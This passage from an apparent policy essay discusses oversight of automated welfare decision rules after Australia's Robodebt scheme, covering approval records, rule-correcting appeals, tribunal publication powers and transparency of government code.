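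Software can fill in most of this. The interpretive choices take the most human time, so it makes sense to record only those that change the result in some realistic case, plus every vague term. A solver can find such cases by comparing alternative translations.

The approver needs enough independence to refuse. A record may contain only approvals because nobody wrote down the objections. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the social services department either finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why not. The same deadline would work for resolving objections to a formal rule.

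### Appeals that correct the rule

The 210 tribunal rulings against Robodebt show why correcting one person's result is not enough. Correcting a single decision may be enough when a clerk makes a mistake, but a mistake in a formal rule affects everyone with similar facts, and most of them will never appeal. Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached tribunal review. After a successful appeal, the agency should therefore suspend the rule, then find and correct the other decisions that depended on it. The version dates in the record make those decisions easier to find.

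Australia has since made this more likely. The Administrative Review Tribunal, created in 2024, can publish anonymised reasons for important decisions and must inform ministers about systemic problems. The effect will depend on how often the tribunal uses these powers. By the end of June 2025, it had finalised 4,358 social security cases, and a month later it had published 104 social security decisions. Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate remedies for individuals but do too little about harm to large groups.

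General rules for automated decisions are still missing. Carney criticises the government's November 2024 consultation paper for ignoring monitoring and enforcement. In July 2026, the government promised a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, but gave few details. These proposals concern the use of automation, whether a person or a model wrote the rules. That is a sensible starting point, since a false debt does the same harm in both cases. But it leaves open whether an agency has to disclose that a model wrote the rule and that nobody checked it.

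People also disagree about how much to publish. One question in the consultation paper was how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about government systems. Carney rejects any such balance in welfare and argues that people should have a right to see the code on request, even if a private company owns it. Secrecy may be justified for a program that selects cases for fraud investigation, because people could use its criteria to avoid detection. It is much harder to justify for code that calculates what a public statute entitles someone to, since anyone can already read the statute.
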